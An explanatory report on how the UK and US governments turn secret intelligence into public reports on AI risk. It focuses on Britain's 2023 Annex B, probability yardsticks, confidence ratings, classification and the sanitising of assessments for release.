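# Secret Intelligence in Public Reports on AI Risk: What Governments Disclose, What They Withhold and Who Can Check

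## What is an intelligence assessment, and why is it secret?

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement by government analysts about what is happening or will probably happen. The analysts write for ministers, presidents and senior officials. They draw on secret material, such as intercepted messages and informants' reports, and on open sources, such as newspapers and research papers. Most assessments stay secret, but governments sometimes base public warnings on them, which give readers the conclusion and only some of the evidence. In recent years, some of these warnings have been about artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known early case is a report that Britain issued before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. In 2026 the United States went further and made part of its testing of AI models secret.

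### Raw intelligence, assessment and decision

Suppose a British agency intercepts a message between two members of a ransomware gang, criminals who lock up computer systems and demand payment. One boasts that the gang used a new AI model to break into a hospital's network in an afternoon. The message is raw intelligence, and the boast may be false. Analysts consider it alongside an informant's report that the gang has bought accounts from an AI company under false names, the company's published safety tests, and a security firm's figures on attacks against hospitals. Their written judgement that criminals are likely to use AI models to break into hospital networks within the next twelve months is an assessment. The health minister who reads it might pay for hospitals to repair their systems, or decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Either choice would be a policy decision compatible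 with the assessment.

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the British prime minister, likens analysis to fitting jigsaw pieces together, and assessment to understanding the whole picture while some pieces are still missing. British analysts are supposed to state their judgements in a form that events can prove wrong. An official called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets their standards. Under PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, all of which the hospital judgement has.

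Analysts in both countries also work under rules meant to keep policy out of their judgements. PHIA tells British analysts to resist any pressure to mould their findings, and the American equivalent, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids judgements influenced by a policy preference. The historian Tom Griffin, in *Estimating the estimators*, traces this ethos to Sherman Kent, an early analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and quotes Kent's wish for analysts "to analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, complained in 1995 that analysts could use this ethos to hide their own ignorance or policy bias, and that a policymaker was often just as able to form an informed opinion. The complaint has some force, though Griffin points out that policy won out over analytical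 independence in the case for the Iraq War, with unhappy results.

Governments don't always act in line with their intelligence assessments. Griffin recounts that in March 2026 *The Washington Post* revealed an American assessment that even a large-scale assault on Iran would be "unlikely" to oust the country's military and clerical establishment. The United States had attacked anyway. The administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed President Trump on the assessment before the attack.

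### Who writes assessments

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually drafts intelligence assessments. Senior representatives from across government then review and endorse them in the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose chair also heads the organisation, before they go to ministers. Secret intelligence is only part of the evidence. The organisation says its staff often use material from the media and think tanks, and also consult academics and private companies. They cover emerging technology, among other subjects.

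The American system is larger. The Director of National Intelligence heads a community of 18 organisations, according to ODNI, and agencies such as the CIA also write their own assessments. The National Intelligence Council makes judgements on behalf of the whole community. Its members are senior analysts and outside experts whom the director appoints and can dismiss. The council's best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes these papers as judgements about the likely course of events, sometimes with more than one possible outcome, and says they focus on foreign developments.

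The written rules should make disagreement easier to find in an American estimate than in a British one. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* provision requires an estimate to include alternative views held by parts of the intelligence community. The British committee aims for agreement, although PHIA asks analysts to tell readers about significant differences they cannot resolve.

ODNI's *Who We Are* acknowledges that most of the council's work is classified, but the council and the wider intelligence community also write some papers for the public. The council has published a survey of long-term global trends every four years since 1997. The community publishes an Annual Threat Assessment, and ODNI announced this year's in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

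The American bodies have had a turbulent year. Tulsi Gabbard, who resigned as director in May 2026, claimed to have dismissed about 500 people, 30 per cent of the office's workforce, and moved the council into the office's headquarters. Under an acting successor, Bill Pulte, the official responsible for the council left and, according to one report that Griffin cites, so did several of its senior staff. Jay Clayton took over in August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Jay Clayton Sworn in as U.S. Director of National Intelligence* (2026). By November he was asking some former employees to come back, according to an NBC News report relayed in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has affected the quality of the council's work.

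### Why assessments are secret

To classify information is to restrict it, by law or official rule, to people who have security clearance and need it for their work. Britain has three tiers, which the 

 sets out in its *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read*. OFFICIAL covers most of what the public sector produces. SECRET is for very sensitive information whose loss could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, and TOP SECRET is for the most sensitive material of all. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, defined them by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security, serious damage, or exceptionally grave damage.

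Governments usually keep intelligence assessments secret to protect sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts and techniques they use to obtain intelligence. If the British government published the gang's message, the gang would change how it communicates. If it published the detail about false names, the gang would ask who had known about them, and the informant might be in danger. Analysts must also protect secret material when they summarise it. Under the American order, they carry its classification markings over to the new document, so a paper based mainly on newspapers can still contain secret passages because of one intercept.

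Other grounds for classification do not involve spying. American officials may classify information about weaknesses in infrastructure, which could include a list of the hospitals that are easiest to attack. They presume that leaking a foreign government's information causes damage. They may even classify a compilation of public items if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone. This rule matters for AI because so much of the underlying information is public.

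Obama's rules also bar officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. Officials who have significant doubt about the need for secrecy should leave the information unclassified. But that provision gives nobody a right to sue, and readers outside government cannot directly see whether officials have followed it. Separate rules govern how secret material is later released.

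### What "likely" means

Analysts mostly express probability in words. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (PHIA, 2025) says this is because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. But readers interpret words differently, and one may take "likely" to mean what another would call "almost certain". The UK therefore uses the probability yardstick, a scale that ties each term to a range of percentages. The American scale, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203), works in the same way but has different ranges.

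| British term | British range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
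| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges have gaps of about five points between them. Defence Intelligence (2023), the Ministry of Defence body that developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s, explains that the scale is broken up "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". An analyst can rarely tell a 35 per cent chance from a 37 per cent one, and a sharp border between two terms would suggest that they can. The American ranges touch, so every number has a term, but a chance of exactly 20 per cent falls under two terms.

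The current British guidance treats all the figures as approximate and rules out complete certainty, so the lowest range starts above 0 per cent and the highest ends below 100. "Realistic possibility" ends just below 50 per cent and the next range begins at about 55, so British analysts, unlike American ones, have no standard term for an even chance.

These differences can mislead anyone who reads public reports from both countries. Suppose an analyst in London and another in Washington both put the chance of the hospital attacks at 42 per cent. The London analyst would write that there is a "realistic possibility" of attacks, and the Washington analyst that they are "unlikely". A newspaper reader would probably think the British warning more serious, although both analysts gave the same estimate.

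### Probability and confidence

Analytic confidence describes how strong the basis is for an analyst's estimate of an event's probability. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. PHIA also asks them to state briefly where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

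In the hospital case, analysts might call the attacks "likely" with low confidence because they have little evidence beyond one criminal's boast. If several AI companies then found the same gang misusing their models, the analysts might still say "likely", but with moderate confidence. Their estimate of the probability would be the same, but new evidence would be less likely to overturn it, which is useful for a minister to know before spending money.

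Likelihood and confidence are difficult to keep apart in practice. In a 2019 paper made public in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University (NIU), part of the American intelligence community, found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" for most papers, and that senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence. Directive 203 has banned that combination since 2015, but the confusion continued. The two measures are hard to separate partly because the same evidence bears on both. NIU gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then reports low confidence in the judgement. Evidence that weak cannot justify near certainty, and the researchers call the statement nonsensical.

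Public texts do not always include both measures. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in 2023, includes the probability yardstick but attaches no confidence ratings to its judgements. Readers can see how likely officials thought a danger was, but not how well supported they thought that judgement was.

### How AI differs from a hidden weapons programme

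A state that builds weapons in secret controls nearly all the evidence about them. Other governments find out through spies, satellites and intercepts, and the public has very little evidence for checking what officials claim. With AI, companies hold much of the key evidence. The British annex counts notable AI systems and reports that academic teams built 13 of the 20 from 2014, while in 2022 industry built 20 out of 21 and academia alone built none. The UK government judged it "highly likely" that governments would lack full insight into private firms' progress. So on some questions, a company's engineers may know more than the analysts writing the secret assessment.

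Such company knowledge is usually a trade secret rather than a state secret. American officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The traditional intelligence estimate is also an awkward fit for AI, because it focuses on foreign developments, while American companies build many of the leading models.

Much of the remaining evidence is already public. Researchers publish papers and test results, and anyone can try a model that a company has released. Outsiders can check a result by repeating the test on a public model, but they have no such way to check an informant's report. In the hospital example, they could test whether the model can find weaknesses in a network. But secret intelligence may be the only evidence of whether the gang intends to use it that way, or of what a foreign laboratory is doing out of public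 view.

Governments have also begun to produce their own evidence through model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for their governments. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and protects classified government systems. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* that President Trump had made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of such systems. Government test results are government information, so American officials can classify those that meet the order's other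 conditions, even when the model is on public sale.

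## What did Britain publish before the 2023 AI summit?

On 25 October 2023, a week before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper and two annexes online. Annex B drew partly on secret intelligence assessments. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the papers the next morning at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called it a "highly unusual step" to publish the government's analysis of AI risks, "including an assessment by the UK intelligence communities".

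Sources differ by a day on the publication date. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), announced publication "today (Thursday 26 October)", but the page itself is dated 25 October, as is the government's official publication record, *Frontier AI* (2023). The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* quoted Annex B before Sunak's speech, and Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* also put publication a day before the speech. Officials probably wrote the press release for the next morning's newspapers.

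The record also shows an update in April 2025, but officials only added a third annex, on scenarios for 2030. They did not revise the forecasts, and the online text of Annex B still matches the original PDF.

### The three papers

The UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, describes what the leading models of 2023 could do, how they might improve, and what harm might follow, from biased decisions to a loss of human control. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, credits the paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its drafters chose to focus on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. Eight outside reviewers commented on the text, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science. According to a note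 in the paper, it represents neither the reviewers' views nor government policy.

The Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wrote the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Its staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and developed five scenarios for 2030. They left out largely benign scenarios because they wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult cases. The experts' estimates of when AI might match people across a broad range of tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

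Annex B, the UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is six pages long and has no named author. The original PDF does not identify the department or agency responsible, and no official page seems to do so either. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) credited the annex's warnings about terrorism and cyber-attacks to the Government Office for Science, probably by mistake, since the press release credits only Annex A to that office.

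Because of this confusion, a reader of The Independent could easily have concluded that British spies were worried about human extinction. Its reporters wrote that the office had used sources including UK intelligence, and then quoted a warning that AI might threaten humanity's existence. But the warning came from the Government Office for Science, whose staff described their evidence as desk research and conversations with experts. They wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, and added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. Annex B contains nothing about extinction or superintelligence. Sunak's speech added to the confusion because he said that "these reports" gave a stark warning, then listed bioweapons, terrorism, crime and loss of control together without saying which paper each came from.

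### What Annex B predicted

Annex B covers generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio or video) up to 2025 and leaves out military uses. Elsewhere it refers to "the next 18 months". Counted from publication, that period would have ended in April 2025. If the drafters meant it to end at the start of 2025, they were probably writing in the summer of 2023.

They mainly concluded that generative AI would more probably amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They ranked digital risks, such as hacking and fraud, as the most likely and the most damaging. They expected risks to political systems to match these in significance as more people adopted the technology. Physical risks would "likely" rise as companies and governments built AI into infrastructure.

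The table sets out the main judgements with their probability terms. The percentages come from the yardstick printed in the annex.

| Subject | What the drafters judged | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled attackers | AI will keep making it easier for them to carry out attacks that were beyond them | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Fraud and other crime | Criminal use of AI will make scams, ransomware, impersonation and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
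| Hacking | AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Terrorism | The need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks that use AI | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Activists and lone actors | They will use AI for ideological, political and personal purposes | Likely | 55–75% |
| Political influence | AI can make disinformation more frequent, more persuasive and larger in scale | None | None |
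| Weapons knowledge | AI can help violent groups assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks | None | None |
| Open-source models | They will be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025 | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Government knowledge | Governments will lack full insight into private companies' progress | Highly likely | 80–90% |

The government judged it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On its own scale, that meant roughly a one in three chance of a very serious development, though most people would find the word reassuring. The drafters expected more immediate trouble from phishing messages tailored to each victim and from AI that copied existing malicious software. They thought experiments in finding new software weaknesses were much less mature. They also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating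 novel malware, a comparison that the scale does not define.

The passages on weapons and political influence, two of the most alarming subjects, contain no probability terms. On weapons, the drafters wrote that AI "can be used" to assemble dangerous knowledge and that companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness. They noted that other obstacles would remain, such as obtaining components and gaining practical skills that can't be learned from a manual, but that these obstacles had been falling and AI could speed up the trend. On politics, they wrote that AI tools could already persuade people on political issues, and warned that fake media could make up a large share of online content by 2026. It is hard to say what events would have proved either passage wrong. Neither is complete by the standard that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment set out two years later, under which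 a judgement needs a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe.

Journalists sometimes added a probability where the drafters had given none. The BBC reported that AI was "likely" to help create faster and larger cyber-attacks by 2025, but in the relevant passage the drafters had written only that AI could be used to create them.

The drafters also judged it almost certain that companies would release larger models, that the race to build the best ones would intensify, and that unanticipated threats would emerge, but anyone following the news in 2023 could have said the same. The judgements about crime and hacking could more easily have been wrong, so they are the ones worth checking against later events.

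### One sentence about the evidence

Annex B describes its evidence in only one sentence, which lists "existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source". It does not specify how much weight each had, and it has no footnotes, whereas the main discussion paper has more than 180. A reader who doubts a claim in Annex B therefore cannot trace it to its source, even if the claim rests on a published paper.

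Readers therefore cannot tell which judgements depend on secret material. Those about criminals and terrorists seem the most likely to, because intercepts and informants can reveal plans that such groups hide. But that part of the annex names no group and describes no incident. It predicts that criminals will adopt AI at about the same pace as everyone else, with a few early adopters. Secret reports may well have supported that prediction, but a sensible person would have guessed the same without them.

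Some of the other judgements had support in public sources. The experts who spoke to the Government Office for Science mostly doubted that open-source models would catch up with the leading companies, which is close to Annex B's conclusion. On watermarking, a way of labelling AI-made content so that people can recognise it, the discussion paper and Annex B both say that authentication solutions "are under development". The discussion paper then explains that users may be able to evade detection, and cites research. Annex B adds only that such solutions "are currently unreliable".

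Annex B, which drew on secret sources, stated that governments' limited view of private companies' progress would make it harder for them to reduce the risks. The Government Office for Science paper, which did not use secret sources, described the same problem and gave reasons for it: AI developed quickly, companies disclosed little about their training data, experts disagreed about how to measure progress, and good tests were scarce. It therefore explained more than Annex B did about why governments had trouble keeping up.

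### Was anything declassified?

The BBC reported that Annex B used "declassified information from intelligence agencies". Declassification is the formal removal of secret status from a document or passage. Neither Sunak's speech nor the press release mentions declassification, and the PDF has no marking to show that it was ever secret. Officials may have formally declassified the material without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

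The official descriptions of the annex differ slightly as well. Sunak called it an assessment "by" the intelligence communities, while officials called it a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments" in the press release. Both could be accurate. The annex reads like the work of intelligence analysts. It is presented as an assessment, includes the probability yardstick and uses the phrase "We assess that". But its drafters listed intelligence assessments among their sources, so the annex was not simply a declassified version of one of them.

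Officials most likely wrote a new paper for release, drawing on secret assessments. The content suits outside readers. The paper starts by defining terms such as "artificial intelligence", includes a chart of how quickly popular apps reached 100 million users, and closes with a concern that "disproportionate public anxiety" could deprive people of AI's benefits. Alternatively, it may have begun as an internal paper, with officials keeping the judgements but removing anything that would expose a source. Either way, the secret assessments themselves were presumably not released.

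A freedom-of-information request might have clarified some of this, but no published response about Annex B's sources seems to exist. The closest is the Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit*, which answered a request about the summit in general rather than the evidence for the annex. Scottish officials released most of the requested correspondence and withheld the rest under exemptions that included those for frank official advice and confidentiality.

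The government left some of its AI assessments unsigned, but in January 2024 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, published one under its own name. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* assessed how AI would affect cyber-attacks over the next two years. Readers still could not see the secret evidence, but they knew which agency to hold responsible for the judgements.

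### What did the secret sources add?

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, December 2023) examined the same dangers and allows a rough comparison. The study was produced for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and drew on public literature and interviews with more than 50 experts from government, academia, industry and civil society.

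They too sorted malicious uses into digital, physical and political threats and concluded that generative AI mostly amplifies existing dangers. They found that AI could help people with less technical skill carry out cyber-attacks, but were less sure that it would lead to wholly new kinds of attack. On weapons, they noted that AI makes obscure information easier to find, but that synthesising a lethal substance is much harder than asking a chatbot about it.

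The Turing study often explains in more detail than Annex B how a threat would work. Annex B lists propaganda, radicalisation and recruitment among the terrorist activities that AI might improve. Janjeva and colleagues considered whether a chatbot with limitless patience could change how people become radicalised. They judged that the process still had a distinctly human element, and suggested that some groups might find AI more useful for glorifying terrorism than for radicalising people. They also urged the Home Office and counter-terrorism police to commission more rigorous research on how terrorists use AI. Annex B mentions child sexual abuse images only in lists, but Janjeva and colleagues described how police could miss real abuse among the fakes and spend scarce time on AI-made images of children whom nobody has physically abused.

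Unlike the Turing study's summary, Annex B gives a probability and a date for many of its judgements and ranks digital risks above the others. Its drafters also sounded somewhat more worried about weapons. They said that the barriers had been falling, whereas Janjeva and colleagues stressed that one of them was still high. Secret evidence might explain that contrast, but so might a difference in emphasis.

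So the secret sources added little that a reader could see, though they may have added more that was not visible. Sunak argued in his speech that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, made a similar point to MPs at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing on 8 November. He said that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test their models properly. This is plausible, and a government would have good reason to keep such knowledge out of a public paper, particularly on weapons. Analysts who had seen secret reports contradicting the public picture would presumably have written something different, so their agreement with outside experts is mildly informative to a reader who trusts them.

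But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Janjeva and colleagues published about six weeks after Annex B and could have read it, and some of their interviewees worked in government. The UK government has said that the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned a separate report from their research centre on AI in intelligence analysis. Government Transformation's article *AI pivotal for national security decisions* names the centre's director as Alexander Babuta, who was also one of the eight reviewers of the October discussion paper. The two papers therefore come from an overlapping circle of people and could share that circle's mistakes, though none of this suggests that the Turing study is biased.

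### How people reacted

Much of the criticism that week was about the summit and extended to the papers. Gill reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks", though he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. At a Royal Society event the day before the speech, Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that the emphasis on frontier risks left out more immediate, everyday ones, according to Computer Weekly. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge complained that the summit would not discuss who stood to gain economic power from AI. Andrew Pakes of the Prospect union objected that the government had excluded workers and unions. Labour's shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle, told The Independent that the government still had no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

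Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on technology's social impact, told the BBC that it made sense for technology firms to talk about long-term risk, since they had more to lose from regulation of their existing products. She added that the government had seemed strongly aligned with the firms over the summer. The Government Office for Science had raised a related concern in Annex A, judging that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said about AI. Coldicutt was more positive about the papers than about the summit. She thought they were "moderating" some of the fervour about futuristic threats and showed a gap between the political and technical positions.

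She had a point. Annex B is mostly about fraud, hacking, fake media and badly secured systems, which were already problems in 2023. The main paper has sections on bias, lost jobs and concentrated market power. The charge of doom-mongering fits the speech better, because Sunak quoted a statement by AI experts that compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war. But he also told listeners it was not something to lose sleep over.

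The government had partly answered its critics in advance. Officials wrote in the press release that the summit would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and that other forums were dealing with other risks. In its summary of engagement before the summit, the government cited its extensive public consultation on AI regulation earlier that year. After the summit, Clifford told the committee that he rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks, because a year was a long time in AI and much more powerful models would arrive in 2024. He agreed that unacceptable bias was a safety risk. He also said that existing models posed relatively little danger, and that AI worsened many old risks rather than creating new ones, much as Annex B had concluded.

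Clifford's answer dealt reasonably well with the complaint that the government cared only about distant catastrophes. It was a weaker response to Pakes, whose objection was about who was included in the discussions, and to Neff, who wanted to talk about economic power.

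## How does a secret assessment become a public report, and what is left out?

The British government does not appear to have explained how its officials turned secret assessments into Annex B. But the American rules for this kind of release are mostly public, and Britain has described parts of its own practice. Together they give a fair idea of who has to agree before a secret judgement is published, and what they cut.

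### Who has to agree

Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on classification markings, whoever originates a piece of information decides how secret it is and should choose the lowest appropriate level. An assessment of AI misuse might draw on reports from three or four agencies, and its writers cannot release other agencies' material on their own authority. Under Executive Order 13526, the official who classified a passage can declassify it, as can that official's successor or a supervisor with the right authority. The Director of National Intelligence can also declassify material about intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the head of the agency it came from, even if that agency objects.

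American agencies can save time later by writing a releasable part, called a tearline, into a secret report. The name comes from paper reports, which an officer could tear along a printed line to pass on only the less sensitive part. A tearline gives the substance of a report without identifying sources, methods or operations. It may still be classified, though at a lower level, because agencies also write tearlines for officials with lower clearances and for allied governments. The rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, which dates from 2012 and was still on the Federation of American Scientists' list of intelligence directives in July 2026.

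Agencies must attach a tearline to any threat report that recipients may not pass on without the originator's permission. However, ODNI exempts National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily brief and "all-source finished products", which would cover most assessments of AI. Someone who has already received the secret version would therefore have to request a releasable one, and journalists cannot make this request. The agency normally has seven days to answer, or at most 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The requester may suggest wording, but the originator must approve it. An agency that refuses must give reasons. The requester can then appeal to the agency's head and, if that fails, have the dispute referred to the Director of National Intelligence.

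A foreign government that supplied some of the material also has a say in what is published. American agencies may leave out of a tearline anything that a foreign government has restricted, and anything from "sensitive liaison sources", meaning foreign services that cooperate discreetly. British officials speak of the control principle, under which the country that supplies intelligence controls its further use. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs on what American officials had told British agencies about how the United States had treated a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had argued that publication might lead the United States to share less intelligence. The judges accepted the control principle in general, but ruled against him largely because an American court had already made the treatment public.

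The drafters then cut whatever could identify a source. ODNI also lets them drop material on counterintelligence and covert action, and an agency head can exempt further kinds of information if the director agrees beforehand. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) directs analysts to rely on the least secret report when several contain similar information of similar credibility. On AI, that will often be a published paper. The directive's most important protection for readers covers sanitised versions, which keep a judgement but drop what would reveal its sources. A sanitised version must match the secret original in its facts, judgements, confidence levels and probability terms, such as "likely" or "unlikely".

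Lawyers check for information about private individuals and for anything a court has barred from release. Policy officials consider diplomacy and current operations. Under the executive order, a senior official may release even a properly classified passage in exceptional cases, if the public interest outweighs the damage. But officials ordinarily have more incentive to withhold than to release. ODNI gives analysts and release officials five principles in order of importance, starting with the needs of the customer and ending with transparency towards the public.

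Political approval is the final step, and the type of text determines how senior the approver must be. For example, only the Secretary of Homeland Security can approve a national terrorism alert. In Britain, ministers are responsible for what the government publishes, though no public document seems to describe the British process in as much detail as the American directives do.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) gives the best view of British practice. It is the "external version" of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The register has existed since 2008 but first followed the structure and content of the secret original in 2023, when the Cabinet Office (2023) adopted what it called a "transparent by default" approach. The deputy prime minister, Dowden, wrote in the *Foreword* that officials had excluded information only where there was a specific reason,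 such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Officials therefore had to justify each cut from the secret document, whereas most intelligence stays secret unless somebody justifies releasing it. The British method should produce a fuller public text, though outsiders cannot count the cuts.

All these checks apply to the wording of a single text. A government could obey every rule about sanitised versions and still give the public a false picture by publishing its alarming assessments of AI and keeping its reassuring ones secret.

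### One paragraph, from secret to public

The ransomware gang that boasted of breaking into a hospital with an AI model can show what the cuts do. The secret assessment, which is invented, might read:

> Criminals are likely to use AI models to break into hospital networks within the next twelve months. We have moderate confidence in this judgement. In a message intercepted on 3 March, a senior member of a ransomware gang told another that they had used an AI model to get into a regional hospital's network in an afternoon. An informant in the gang, whose earlier reports have mostly proved accurate, says the gang bought eleven accounts from an AI company under false names. A partner country's intelligence service has linked the gang to two similar break-ins. Some analysts think the gang member was exaggerating, because the hospital had not fixed a well-known software flaw that a competent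 hacker could have used without AI.

After review, the public might see this:

> Criminals are likely to use AI models to break into hospital networks within the next twelve months. At least one group claims to have done so already. Hospitals should install security updates promptly.

| What the editors cut | Why | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence rating | No security reason; perhaps to keep the warning short | No way to tell a well-supported judgement from a thin one |
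| The intercepted message | The gang would change how it communicates | The claim could be a public threat, a confession or, as here, a private boast |
| The informant and the eleven accounts | The gang could work out who had talked | The best support for part of the boast, and some idea of the gang's scale |
| The partner's two cases | The partner has not agreed to release | One incident seems to be involved, when there may have been three |
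| The analysts' doubts | The flaw might identify the hospital | No hint that AI may have made little difference |

These cuts hide both reasons to believe the warning, such as the informant's good record, and reasons to doubt it. Readers of the public version therefore cannot tell whether the secret evidence makes the case stronger or weaker.

The editors could also have kept the words "moderate confidence" and added that other reporting supports part of the group's account, but that some analysts doubt AI was essential. This would not have endangered anyone, because none of it identifies the hospital, the informant or the partner. Leaving out the doubts would mislead readers, though it probably would not break ODNI's rule about matching the original, because every sentence that remains is accurate.

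American police sometimes get more help in judging a secret source than newspaper readers do. When an agency passes on an unevaluated report of a threat to a particular person or place in the United States, ODNI requires an unclassified tearline that rates the source's credibility as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". The agency should also include whatever context it safely can. Annex B gave its readers no comparable rating or context.

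### Four public documents on AI

Four recent publications show how much the evidence in public documents can vary. The shortest, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), is a three-page statement issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave the American agencies' collective view in March. The British register followed in July. Unlike the others, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports the results of tests that the institute ran itself.

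| Publisher | Type of document | Probabilities for AI risks | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Call to action for business leaders | None | None |
| ODNI | Yearly survey of threats | None, though other sections use terms such as "probably" | General statements without sources |
| UK Government | Register of 95 risks | None for AI as such; percentage bands for sudden events such as cyber-attacks | An account of the method, but not of the secret reports |
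| UK AI Security Institute | Summary of two years of testing | None; the authors say it is not a forecast | Combined scores, comparisons with human experts, repeated runs and margins of error |

None of the four gives a probability for a danger from AI itself. Annex B did so for several, whatever its other faults.

The Five Eyes statement has six signatures, two of them American, including that of the NSA's head of cyber security. The signatories wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not say how many months, what the industry expected, or what event would show that the change had come. Near the end they made a more modest claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. A business leader could reasonably take the statement to mean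 either that the transformation is months away or only that assumptions need frequent review. Most of the text is advice, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems, which the signatories acknowledged was not new. The advice is sound even if the forecast is wrong, so the missing evidence matters less than it would if the agencies had asked for something costly. Six agencies also had to agree on the wording, which tends to make it more general.

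The ODNI report covers AI in about a page. It calls AI a defining technology of the century, describes China as the most capable competitor, and says that people must keep control of the machines. It states as fact that combatants have used AI to influence targeting in recent conflicts, but names none. It also predicts that AI's impact on all industries will grow in the coming years, which is so general that it is unlikely to be wrong. Its most specific claim is that China aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, an ambition the Chinese government had already published in 2017.

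Secrecy alone does not explain why the AI passage is so thin. In other sections, the analysts estimate that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members and judge that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They also cite a research institute in Oslo for a figure on armed conflicts. Those subjects are at least as sensitive as AI. The analysts could have used a probability term or cited a public study here too without exposing anyone.

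The assessment also left some subjects out. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that it treated AI far more prominently than the 2024 and 2025 assessments did, but did not meaningfully discuss AI in disinformation or election interference. Intelligence leaders had talked about both at length in 2024. Defense One noted that the Trump administration and its party have since dismantled government and university efforts against misinformation. A reader can't tell whether analysts changed their minds about the danger, kept their findings secret, or avoided a subject that the administration disliked.

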